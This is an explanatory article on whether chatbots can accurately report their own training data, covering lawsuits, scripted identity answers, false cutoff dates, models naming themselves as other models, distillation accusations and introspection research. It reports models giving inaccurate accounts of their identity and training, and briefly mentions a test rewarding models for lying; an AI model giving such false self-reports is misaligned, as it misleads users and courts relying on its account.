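# Do language models know what they were trained on? The limits of what chatbots say about their training data

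## What it would mean for a chatbot to know its training data

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from the text its developer trained it on. Developers gather that text from websites, books, computer code and sometimes their own users, and many keep the details secret. People who want to know whether a particular book, website or private archive was included therefore often ask the chatbot. The reliability of its answer depends on how the chatbot produces it, what training leaves behind in the model, and how much of that the model can report.

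In March 2023, within a day of the public release of Google's chatbot Bard, the AI researcher Kate Crawford asked it where its dataset came from. *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the reply, which listed public datasets (from sites such as Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Overflow), "Google's internal data" (with Google Search and Gmail as examples) and data from partner companies. Crawford posted a screenshot. According to Information Age's *Google denies training its AI with your emails* (2023), she assumed the answer was wrong, since otherwise Google was "crossing some serious legal boundaries". A Google account replied on 21 March that Bard "is not trained on Gmail data".

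The Register's *Google says it did not train its AI chatbot Bard* reported a second denial from a Google spokesperson, along with a claim by Blake Lemoine, a former employee whom Google had fired for leaking secrets, that the company had indeed used Gmail text. An outsider now had conflicting statements from a chatbot, a company and a former employee, and could not settle the question by asking again. Bard might have produced the same list or a different one, and neither would have been new evidence. Google has since repeated its denial. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* covers another round of reports and denials in November 2025, and Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) states that the company does not train its foundation models on personal emails. Google's statements deserve more weight than Bard's because Google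 holds the files and must answer for a false statement about them, but it is also an interested party. Crawford complained that researchers have "no way to know" what such models learned from, because the companies will not tell them.

Google's research paper on LaMDA, the model underneath Bard, gives the make-up of its first-stage training data, which Willison quotes: 50% dialogue from public forums; 12.5% each from a collection of web text called C4, from programming sites and from English Wikipedia; and 6.25% each from other English web pages and from non-English ones. The shares add up to 100% without Gmail. But they describe LaMDA a year before Bard's release, and Google may have added other data later. Willison thought it unlikely that Google had added emails, because it tightly restricts its staff's access to private mail and a leak of one user's messages to another would be a catastrophe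 for the company. Bard's answer was partly right, since the breakdown includes Wikipedia and programming question-and-answer sites, but the wording of Bard's list did not distinguish them from Gmail.

Newer documents are not always more specific. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro models on the European market, gives "user chats with Gemini Apps" as an example of the user data Google trains on but does not mention Gmail.

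### Who relies on the answer

Writers have used such answers as evidence in court. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed by Jonathan Alter and eleven other nonfiction writers against OpenAI and Microsoft, cites an early reply in which ChatGPT said that the journalist Julian Sancton's book *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* "is included in my training ...". For each of the other eleven writers, the complaint instead cites the presence of their books in Books3, a collection of pirated books similar in size to one that OpenAI used, and ChatGPT's accurate, detailed summaries of them. A general paragraph also lists Sancton among the Books3 authors, but the paragraph about his own book cites only ChatGPT's reply and the pirated copies available online. The complaint mentions the reply in two passages, and neither includes the question that prompted it.

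The same complaint alleges that OpenAI later recalibrated ChatGPT to stop it from divulging details of its training data. If so, the earlier answer may still have been true. But OpenAI would have changed what ChatGPT says about its past training without changing that training, so the answers must depend on something else as well.

Three months before, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, had used a ChatGPT reply in much the same way. Its *Class Action Complaint* (2023) introduces the reply with the words "ChatGPT itself admits as much". The reply is mostly conditional, stating that it is "possible" that some of the books were under copyright, and that "if" any copyrighted material was in the data, the owners had not consented. A few lines earlier, the complaint cites much better evidence, OpenAI's written comments to the US patent office, which acknowledge that its training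 datasets include copyrighted works.

Journalists also draw inferences of this kind. In TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT*, a reporter asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek whether it was smarter than Gemini. It referred to itself as ChatGPT, which the reporter took as possible proof that its maker had trained it on OpenAI's models. When a colleague asked directly whether it was ChatGPT, it answered no. Teachers and examiners have a related interest, because a model's good answer to a hard question is impressive only if the question and its answer were absent from the training data. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, makes this point by comparing the model to a student who has memorised the answer key. The easiest way for teachers and examiners to check is to ask the model.

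### How a chatbot is made

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that it uses to turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and computes a penalty called the loss. If the model assigned probability *p* to the correct token, the loss is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection of text, which for LaMDA was 1.56 trillion words.

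The result can continue a text but is poor at conversation. Later stages of training, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google lists instruction data (examples of requests and good responses), reinforcement learning data (tasks on which the model earns rewards) and human preferences between answers. Some developers include examples that teach the model its name and maker. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, and customers can often do it too.

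After training, the weights normally stay fixed. When a user types a question, the operator has usually placed a system prompt before it. This prompt may give the model's name, its maker and its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data supposedly contains nothing. Willison cites a leaked example that begins by telling the model it is "Assistant, a large language model trained by OpenAI". Some chatbots, including Bard, can also search the web and add the results to the conversation. The model computes its reply token by token from the weights and the text in front of it. It does not access the training data, which stays on the developer's machines, and it answers a question about its dataset through the same computation as a question about any other subject.

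### Four meanings of "know"

The question of whether a model knows that it trained on Sancton's book can be about the developer's records, the book's effect on the model's weights, what the model can do with the book's content, or what it can accurately report about the book as a source. In practice, these questions can have different answers.

The developer may hold a training record, meaning the data and documentation that show which texts it used, at which stage and how often. The model has no access to this record, and few outsiders do. The OLMo 2 and Pythia model families are exceptions because, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes, their makers publish the complete pretraining data. Even a published record has to match the exact model. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which compares models' first-person talk with their training text, used a published corpus that was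 only a proxy for the OLMo 2 training mixture, so its figures for that model are approximate. A list of datasets can also include a book the model was never trained on, because a training run may use only part of a dataset or a filter may remove the file at the last step.

If the training run included the book, the book changed the model's weights and is a member of the training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses *D* for everything the model trained on, and defines a text *x* as a member if *x* ∈ *D* and a non-member if *x* ∉ *D*. For a fair comparison, the non-members should resemble the members in date, style and subject. In real collections, the distinction is less clear. If a reviewer quoted the first page of *Madhouse* on a website that the developer scraped, the page can be a member while the book is not. Popular passages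 also appear in many copies.

Training on a document changes a model's weights, but the change need not be recognisable afterwards. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei and Shahzad (2026) re-ran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of a small OLMo 2 model, adding one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs matched for domain and difficulty. A single exposure made a document more probable to the model on average, but rarely by enough to identify that document as part of the training data. A book that appears once in a training run can leave as little trace. Researchers call a model's ability to reproduce a training text word for word, or nearly so, memorisation, and its extent varies widely between books. For one 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives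 an extraction figure of about 39% for *A Game of Thrones* and under half a per cent for *A Little Life*.

A model can also learn a book's content from secondary sources. When the comedian Sarah Silverman sued OpenAI over her memoir, Fortune (2023) asked whether ChatGPT had taken in a pirated copy or just enough reviews and online chatter to pass for an expert. A good summary is consistent with either. Sometimes the secondary source is recognisable in the answer. In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to summarise Philip K. Dick's novel *The Man in the High Castle* from the book and not from any adaptation, but the model returned the plot of the television series. The novel may still have been in its training data, because the content of an answer is a poor guide to its origin. Even exact wording is not proof, as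 the title of another paper states: *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025).

The Authors Guild complaint addresses this by arguing that ChatGPT's summaries usually contain details absent from reviews and other public material, so the model must have been trained on whole books. The argument is valid, and better than relying on the chatbot's word. But it assumes that the details appear nowhere else, which is hard to establish for a famous book when the dataset covers much of the web and is not public.

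Finally, a model can report what it was trained on, but the report may be wrong. A model could train on *Madhouse* many times, summarise every chapter, and still answer no when someone asks whether the book was in its training data. It could also answer yes about a book that appeared in its training data only through reviews, or about one that does not exist. Next-token prediction does not require the answer to agree with the summary, let alone with the developer's files.

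### True answers and access to one's own history

A self-report here is a model's answer to a question about its own training. ChatGPT's yes to Sancton is a self-report, and it may well be true. But the answer draws on the model's own history only if it depends on something that training on this particular book left in the weights, so that it would have been different if the developer had excluded the book and changed nothing else. A model can be right without drawing on that history. If it answers yes for every well-known book, it will be right about all the well-known books in its data. If it finds a list of its datasets through a web search, it will be right in the same way as any reader of that list.

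Philosophers call the stronger kind of self-knowledge privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with the example of a hungry person, who feels the hunger while everyone else has to infer it from her face, her words or a measurement. For a language model, privileged access means knowledge of itself that an outside observer with the same public information would lack.

Researchers disagree about whether a report must meet that standard to count as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a weaker test: the report must be accurate, and the internal state it describes must have helped to cause it. Their case study was a model that correctly reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, after looking at a sentence it had just written. Song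 and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this test is too permissive. It would count a person as introspecting when she reads a thermometer to report her own temperature, although anybody else could read the same thermometer. They also found that a different model, given the same prompt and text, could infer the sampling temperature just as well.

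The stricter standard is the useful one for training data. A model might write a detailed summary of *Madhouse* and then conclude from the detail that it must have trained on the book. That conclusion depends on the model's training, so it might meet the less strict standard. But Sancton could draw the same conclusion from the summary himself, so the model's claim would give him no new evidence.

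Training history is also harder for a model to report than a current setting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "introspection" for access to present internal states, and suggests terms such as self-knowledge for facts about the model, such as how it would respond to a given question. Which books a developer used is a fact about the past, and the model can access it from within only if the weights preserve where some content came from as well as the content itself. People often remember a fact without its source. Most adults know the capital of France but could not name the book or teacher they learned it from.

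The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results on whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. Neither experiment included questions about training data.

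## Where a chatbot's answer about its training comes from

A chatbot's answer about its training is computed from its weights and the text in front of it. The weights may reflect examples that the developer wrote about the model, web text about AI systems, and text that other models generated. The text in front of it includes the system prompt and the wording of the question. The model can also infer things about its training from its own abilities. Any of these can lead to a true answer, and a user who sees only the answer usually cannot tell which one produced it.

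### Answers the developer wrote in advance

Marin is an open project in which developers from Stanford, Open Athena and other institutions build language models. It has published a dataset of short conversations about one of its models, Marin's Latest MoE. Each conversation ends with the reply the model should learn to give, and a label marks the fact discussed as known or unknown.

| Subject of the question | Reply in the training example |
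|---|---|
| Who trained the model | "I was trained by the Marin Community." |
| Whether it is a repackaged DeepSeek model | It is still Marin's own model, though some of its data is "derived from open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Kimi, and GLM" |
| Whether it is really Gemini | "No. I am Marin's Latest MoE, trained by the Marin Community." |
| Its release date | "That information is not known, so I should not guess." |
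| Whether it is a transformer | "That information is not known, so I should not guess." |

DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are Chinese model families whose weights anyone can download. The reply that mentions them is what people hope for when they ask a chatbot about its data. It names specific sources and is presumably true, because Marin's developers wrote it and know what they used. But post-training raises the probability of this sentence in the same way it would any other. If the developers had kept the example but left the DeepSeek text out of the training run, the model would very likely give the same reply.

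The refusals are scripted too. Marin's developers certainly know whether they built a transformer, the standard design for language models. "Unknown" in this dataset seems to mean that the fact is missing from the short profile behind the examples. A user who gets this reply learns only that the profile left the fact out, not whether it is secret, lost or hard to establish. Some replies also don't quite answer their questions. When asked whether the organisation hosting the model also develops it, the scripted reply only lists who maintains it. A model trained on such pairs can learn to answer a whole area of questions with a stock sentence.

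The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has done the same for its open model OLMo with 24 hard-coded examples. They cover the model's name, its maker, the fact that it is not ChatGPT, and how it was trained. The answer about training describes two stages, pretraining on a large set of texts and then fine-tuning to follow instructions. However, Ai2's *Going beyond open data* (2025) lists five datasets for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant, one each for pretraining, a middle stage, supervised fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning. The scripted answer is a fair summary for a casual user, but it leaves out most of these stages.

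Ai2 used nearly the same questions for Tülu, another of its assistants, but changed the answers to cover, for example, the breed of camel Tülu is named after and the three stages of its training. The Tülu examples also include a forecast that OLMo will have 70 billion parameters and is "expected in early 2024", whereas in the OLMo version Ai2 has already released several OLMo models. Facts taught this way go out of date unless somebody edits them. Both sets also include a question about the model's favourite drink, with a scripted reply that it has no preferences but is "partial to kombucha", and the training procedure treats this reply the same way as the answer about the number of training stages.

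### A false cutoff date

OLMo 2 13B, a smaller model in the same family, gave users a knowledge cutoff of August 2023, but its pretraining data ended in December 2022. A user who believed the later date would have trusted the model on eight months of events for which it had little or no training text.

With most chatbots, the investigation would have stopped there, but Ai2 had all the training data and a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and that data. Ai2 ran it on an answer that mentioned a last update in August 2023 and found the same wording in post-training examples. Ai2 concludes that the model "may have learned" the date from them. A match alone shows only that the training data contained the sentence, not that the model learned the date from it. Here the dates provide further evidence. Text collected up to December 2022 could hardly have mentioned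 an update in August 2023, so the wording must have entered at a later stage.

Ai2 then removed material containing knowledge cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32B model. Its post does not report what cutoff date the 32B model gives. If the August date had disappeared along with the examples, that would be stronger evidence than the match. The idea of a single cutoff is also somewhat ambiguous. Developers often write or collect post-training examples long after the pretraining data ends, so a model can have trained on a few texts from 2023 and still know very little about that year.

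The model's weights did contain information about the true cutoff date, at least indirectly. The model had trained on a lot of text about 2022 and little about 2023, so an observer could have estimated the cutoff by quizzing it on events month by month. But the model's own statement about its cutoff followed the scripted sentence.

### The system prompt

An operator can also supply the answer at the start of the conversation. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) tested this effect on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K3, by adding one line to the system prompt that assigned an identity, such as "You are Claude". In 29 of 38 pairings of a model with another model's name, the model accepted the false name at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the name Kimi in all ten runs.

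When a line in the prompt assigned the models another model's name, the knowledge cutoffs they gave changed to match that name. Their weights and training history had not changed, so the cutoffs could not be reports of that history. The models had presumably learned facts about the other model from their training text and repeated those.

Users seldom see the system prompt, and companies that resell access to models sometimes insert hidden text of their own. Researchers look for this text by sending a single short word, such as "hi", and checking how many tokens the provider counts. If the count is more than about ten, something else is in the prompt. Most operators have no reason to lie about a model's name or cutoff, so a chatbot that repeats these from its system prompt is probably right. But users can't tell from a name and a date whether the training data included a particular book.

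### Web text about AI models

Without a scripted answer or a system prompt, a model relies on its pretraining. Li, Zhuang and colleagues explain in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) that a language model has no information about what it is unless training provides it. Otherwise, it continues with patterns from general text, which mentions many other models.

The patterns have changed over time. *LLMs roleplay characters* says that the developers of the first chatbots had no text about such assistants to train on, only fiction about robots and computers, whereas a model today trains on plenty of text about how language models behave. A commenter on *Some models don’t identify with their official name* (2026) says that some models with pretraining data from before 2022, and no name in their fine-tuning data, call themselves Siri or Alexa. After its release, ChatGPT became the obvious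 name for an AI that answers questions in a chat window, and many models from other companies called themselves ChatGPT.

Nearly all of a model's pretraining data was written before the model existed, so it may contain detailed descriptions of older systems but almost nothing about the model itself. This probably explains why GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 in a case that Li and colleagues list. It may also explain answers like Bard's about its dataset. Most of the many web descriptions of language models' training data mention Wikipedia and GitHub. A model that reproduces a typical list will be partly right about its own data, because developers tend to use the same sources.

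### How often models give the wrong name

A model's name is the easiest part of its history to check because the right answer is well known. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a March 2026 test of 102 models without a system prompt. The test used questions such as "What is your name?", Chinese translations of those questions, and plain greetings. Of the 102 models, 38 identified themselves as a different model at least once, either in the answer or in the written reasoning before it. (The post's introduction gives 36, but 64 models were consistent, which leaves 38.) DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its responses and Kimi K2.5 in 39%.

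A later sweep was larger and better controlled. The researcher started with 238 models on a service that resells access to many companies' systems, kept the 180 that had at least one provider with no sign of hidden prompts, and added ten open-weight models run separately. The researcher then asked each of the 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", five times in each of eight languages, without a system prompt. That makes 320 answers per model and about 60,000 in all. Another language model extracted the name or maker from the answers.

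About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, and about 8% of all answers, across models and languages, contained a wrong name. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers, so a minority of models produced most of the errors. The 60% figure also depends heavily on the number of questions. If the attempts are independent, a model that errs in 0.3% of its answers has a 62% chance of at least one error in 320 attempts (1 − 0.997³²⁰). Most models get their own name right nearly all the time, as one would expect if their developers had trained them to.

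English questions produced the fewest errors and Japanese questions the most. Claude Opus 4.8 made errors only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often made them in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. One plausible reason is that developers write most identity examples in one or two languages, and what the models learn from them transfers imperfectly to other languages.

The models also differed in how consistent their errors were. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 or K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100% of the time. Some OLMo assistants gave ChatGPT as their wrong name with similar consistency, even though Ai2 has written an example in which the model denies being ChatGPT. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those names included more than a dozen identities.

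Indirect questions can produce far higher rates. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about a model's name, maker and country inside puzzles, stories and images, and followed up evasive answers up to three times with increasingly direct questions. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82% across 16 models. It fell from 61% to 11% between two successive versions of Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest that stronger identity training may explain these drops, but they did not test this. iFlytek's Spark had changed in the same direction earlier. Users had found it apparently naming OpenAI as its developer, but by the time Li and colleagues tested it, it answered every question about its identity with the same correct paragraph.

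### What a wrong name shows about copying

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a common and legitimate way for companies to make cheaper versions of their own models. In the same statement, Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot, which makes Kimi. So when a Kimi model calls itself Claude, many people take this as confirmation that it was trained on Claude's outputs.

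They have some grounds for this explanation. If a developer trains a model on millions of Claude's replies without filtering out those in which Claude gives its name, the model will learn to produce similar replies. This also explains consistent answers better than general confusion does, since a model with no settled identity should give varied answers, as Perceptron Mk1 did.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, provided further evidence. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that, in a run on 17 July, K3 called itself Claude in four of ten attempts with an empty system prompt. None of the other six models misidentified itself when asked the same question. The post also summarises a study in which Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the beginning of K3's reply and K3 completed it with dated version names such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101. Greenblatt's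 comparison models, from the Qwen and GPT families, never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples each.

According to the same post, real Claude models never use the dated names about themselves, so K3 probably did not learn them from Claude's ordinary introductions. Programmers write these names into software that calls Claude, and K3 could have picked them up from public code or from Moonshot's own records of requests to Claude. Only the second source would support the accusation. Greenblatt also found that most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to a single phrasing of the question.

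A model can also take in another model's answers by accident. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it pretrained its V3 base model only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees that the later R1 model did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model would have taken in whatever AI-generated text was already on the internet. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in this explanation and has not published the data. But people post many chatbot conversations online, and a model trained on them could call itself ChatGPT even if nobody at DeepSeek had asked ChatGPT a question.

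Treating a wrong name as proof of copying also leads to conclusions that few people would accept. When asked in Chinese in the March sweep, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in one answer and DeepSeek in another. One reader of *Some models don't identify with their official name* wondered whether Anthropic had then trained Claude on DeepSeek, and another replied that this was extremely unlikely. A more ordinary explanation is that Chinese web text about AI assistants often mentions DeepSeek.

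The "wrong" name can even be correct. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding Kimi users' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as Kimi's. In one instance Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests. If the accusation is true, some users who read "I'm Claude" in a Kimi window may have been talking to Claude, and that reply would not be evidence about Kimi's weights. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot used the answers for training, which could also explain why Kimi gives Claude's name.

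Li and colleagues found that seven of the 27 models they studied gave wrong information about their identity. To test whether such models were copies of the ones they claimed to be, the researchers gave the models the same inputs and measured how similar the answers were, partly by comparing the frequencies of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Versions of one model resembled each other closely, while the models that misidentified themselves differed from the ones they claimed to be. Li and colleagues concluded that these models were not copies and were hallucinating, meaning that they produced plausible but false statements. This is good evidence against the theory that a company had put a new label on someone else's model. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained on millions of ChatGPT's answers, among many other texts, can still end up with different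 word frequencies.

The July experiment also compared styles and found that a model's style does not always match the name it gives. In tests that offered a reward for lying, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 88% of its answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you". Kimi K3 did so in 11%, whether or not the prompt told it that it was Claude. GLM 5.2, by contrast, gave its own name correctly in all ten unprompted runs, but when the prompt called it Claude, its use of such phrases rose from 12% to 42%. It also used "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, against 1% for the real Claude, as if exaggerating Claude's style. GLM had evidently learned a distinct idea of how Claude talks, which asking for its name would not have revealed.

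Kimi K3 stopped calling itself Claude even though its training data had not changed. When the researchers tested it again on 20 July, it gave its own name ten times out of ten and did not claim to be Claude in any of 40 further samples. They suspect that Moonshot had changed how it served the model.

In terms of probability, a wrong name should raise the odds of distillation by the ratio

P(wrong name | distillation) ÷ P(wrong name | no distillation).

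Web text, missing identity examples and rerouted requests all increase the lower figure. Developers who distil can reduce the upper one by replacing "Claude" with their own model's name before training. The ratio is probably still above one for a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong name in several languages, but no one has measured it. There is better support for the more modest conclusion that such a model was probably trained on a good deal of text that associates an assistant's voice with that name. This conclusion leaves open who put the text there and whether they meant to.

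Records of who sent which requests are more direct evidence of that. The political dispute over Kimi K3 depended on evidence of this kind, which outsiders could not inspect. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, according to a CNN report carried by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers objected that the evidence was missing. Anthropic's account logs could show that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but showing that Moonshot trained on them would require its own files.

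### Reasoning from ability

A model can also infer an answer. It might conclude that it was trained on a novel because it can recount the plot. This inference is weak because the plot can come from another source. DeepSeek-R1's summary of *The Man in the High Castle*, for example, followed the television series.

It is also hard to tell from a model's skills what it was trained on. Ai2 gives the example of a model that correctly gave the number of ways to choose four items from ten, which is 210. The entire expression, including the result, appears several times in the model's training data, so the model may have calculated the number, remembered it or done some of both. Its output would be the same in every case. A model's failure to reproduce a text doesn't show that the text was absent from its training data either, because the model may have trained on it once and retained too little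 to reproduce any of it.

In the March sweep, the researcher asked several models how they knew who they were. Kimi K2 Thinking replied that its identity was "a property of my system: my weights, my training data, my architecture". In one run, Kimi K2.5 replied to the suggestion that it was not Claude by saying that it could not "actually inspect my own source code or weights". K2.5's reply describes a language model more accurately, but people often say the same about language models, so the reply need not reflect any insight into K2.5 itself.

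Krishna and Jain found a related kind of answer, the hedged guess, in which a model says that if it had to choose, it might come from a certain company. They counted these guesses separately from direct claims. For MiniMax-M2.5, including them and other indirect statements raised the share of conversations with a false identity from 82% to 96%. Their puzzles prompted the model to deduce an answer, much as a question such as "Do you think my novel was in your training data?" does.

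### Leading questions

The wording of a question also supplies information. The sweep of 190 models included a second set of questions, in English and Chinese, of the form "Are you X?" The names were those of ten real assistants, excluding the model's own family, and three invented ones, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. Since the invented assistants don't exist, the share of yes answers about them shows how readily a model agrees to any name.

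Models accepted the name Qwen most often, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama. If suggestion alone explained the answers, models should have accepted all the names about equally often. The question seems to bring out an identity more easily when the model already has some tendency towards it.

Li and colleagues cite an earlier case of this from Bard. A user asked it in Chinese whether Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had developed it, and it said yes. Asked whether Google had developed it, it said no. It still said Baidu had developed it when the user switched to English. Bard's first answer became part of the text from which it computed the later ones, so it was likely to stay consistent. This could explain why it denied that Google had developed it, which a habit of saying yes cannot.

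A leading question can also produce a true answer. After Qwen3.5 Plus had said that it came from Google, the researcher suggested its real name. It agreed at once and correctly named the laboratory that made it. Someone who saw only this last reply might think the model knew its origin, although the researcher had just supplied the model's name. To help prevent the opposite error, accepting a false name, the Marin dataset includes examples in which a user insists that the model is Gemini or GLM and the scripted reply denies it. Such training may help with the names it covers, but it doesn't show the model how to respond to a user who insists that it trained on her blog.

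This is why it matters that Sancton's complaint omits the question put to ChatGPT. "Which books about polar exploration did you train on?" would have required the model to produce the title itself, while "Was *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* in your training data?" would have supplied the title and required only a yes. A reader of the complaint cannot tell which kind of question was asked, or how ChatGPT would have answered the same question about a book that does not exist.

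### True answers that the model learned as facts

Most people know where they were born because someone told them, and they are usually right even though they don't remember the event. A Marin model that lists DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM among its sources is likewise repeating information it was given. Its answer is somewhat less reliable than a line in the project's documentation, because the model may garble it.

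Knowledge of this kind is limited to what the developer's examples cover. The training data of the OLMo 2 32B assistant contains about 3.2 billion documents, and no developer will write an example about each. The scripted facts and the system prompt will almost never cover a particular book or web page that someone asks about. The answer then has to come from general text about AI, inference, the wording of the question, or something that training on that document left in the weights.

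## What training leaves in the model about its sources

The way a developer prepares a document for training partly determines what the document leaves in the model's weights. Suppose a blogger reviews *Madhouse at the End of the Earth*, a book about the polar ship Belgica, and a developer's crawler downloads the page. Preparation usually removes most of the information about where the review came from before the model trains on it.

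### From a web page to the weights

The crawler stores the page with its address. Software then extracts the text and removes menus, adverts and other material that repeats across a site. Most developers start from very large crawls of this kind, as Fan, Hashemi and colleagues explain in *Beyond URLs* (2025), and then filter out poor pages and near-duplicates.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a crawler that processes about a billion pages a day. StepFun uses six small scoring programs to sort web pages into five quality tiers and keeps the top three. It also thins out overly large groups of similar pages. If several sites had copied the blogger's review, deduplication might keep one of the copies and delete the original. StepFun also rephrases some of the most informative passages or turns them into questions and answers.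 A model can then learn a review's content without training on any of the reviewer's sentences.

The next step is to convert the text into tokens and pack them into sequences of a fixed length, 4,096 tokens in the experiments of Fan and colleagues. Several short documents can share a sequence, while a long document takes up many. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) prevented their models from using one document in a sequence to predict the next. This improved the results and made training 25% faster for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports doing the same for a Tamil language model by splitting each packed sequence at the markers that end a document. When documents are separated this way, the model predicts each token of the review only from the review's earlier tokens.

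For a review with the tokens *x*₁ to *x*_T, the average loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Every term in the sum is about the next token of the text. If the blogger's address is not part of the text, no term rewards the model for being able to name it.

The software then changes the weights slightly:

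θ_new = θ − η · (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient for token *i*, the direction of weight change that would raise that token's loss fastest. N is the number of tokens in the batch, and η is the learning rate, which Fan and colleagues set to at most 0.0003. Their batches contain about 2.06 million tokens, so a 1,000-token review would make up about 1/2,000 of one batch. A training run of 100 billion tokens has about 48,500 batches. In practice, the update also blends in gradients from earlier batches. The software keeps the new weights and discards the individual gradients.

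### How the source goes missing

Ordinary pretraining does not give the model the web address of each page. Gao and colleagues point out that many web datasets include these addresses, but that standard training treats all pages as the same kind of sample. For example, a joke about Apple's Tim Cook and a biography of him have no label to tell them apart.

Some information about sources reaches the model because it is part of the text, such as a byline or the title at the top of an article. Cleaning removes some of it, and splitting documents into sequences separates much of the rest from the passages it describes. A book of 120,000 tokens fills about 30 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and its title page is in the first. When the model trains on the other 29, the title is absent unless the text repeats it.

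Many texts also teach the same thing. A model could learn that the Belgica spent a winter in the ice from *Madhouse*, the blogger's review, an encyclopaedia or the memoirs of the crew. Training on each of these makes similar words more probable, partly by changing the same weights. The weights contain only the accumulated result, which does not show which of the texts contributed to it.

The comparison with a sum is imperfect because a large model has billions of weights, and a text with unusual wording can change them in a way that few other texts do. Otherwise models could not memorise long passages. But a model can reproduce a passage word for word and still have no information about which website or file the developer took it from.

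### The reversal curse

Even when a document in the training data includes its title, the title usually comes before the text, so the model learns to predict the text from the title. Someone who shows the model a passage and asks where it comes from needs it to predict the title from the text.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models often cannot make this switch. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name always came first in one set of facts, and the description always came first in another. They then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

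| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The failure also appeared in the model's probabilities. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible, did not help. But models could easily reverse the original statement when it was in the prompt, so the problem lies in what they retain from training.

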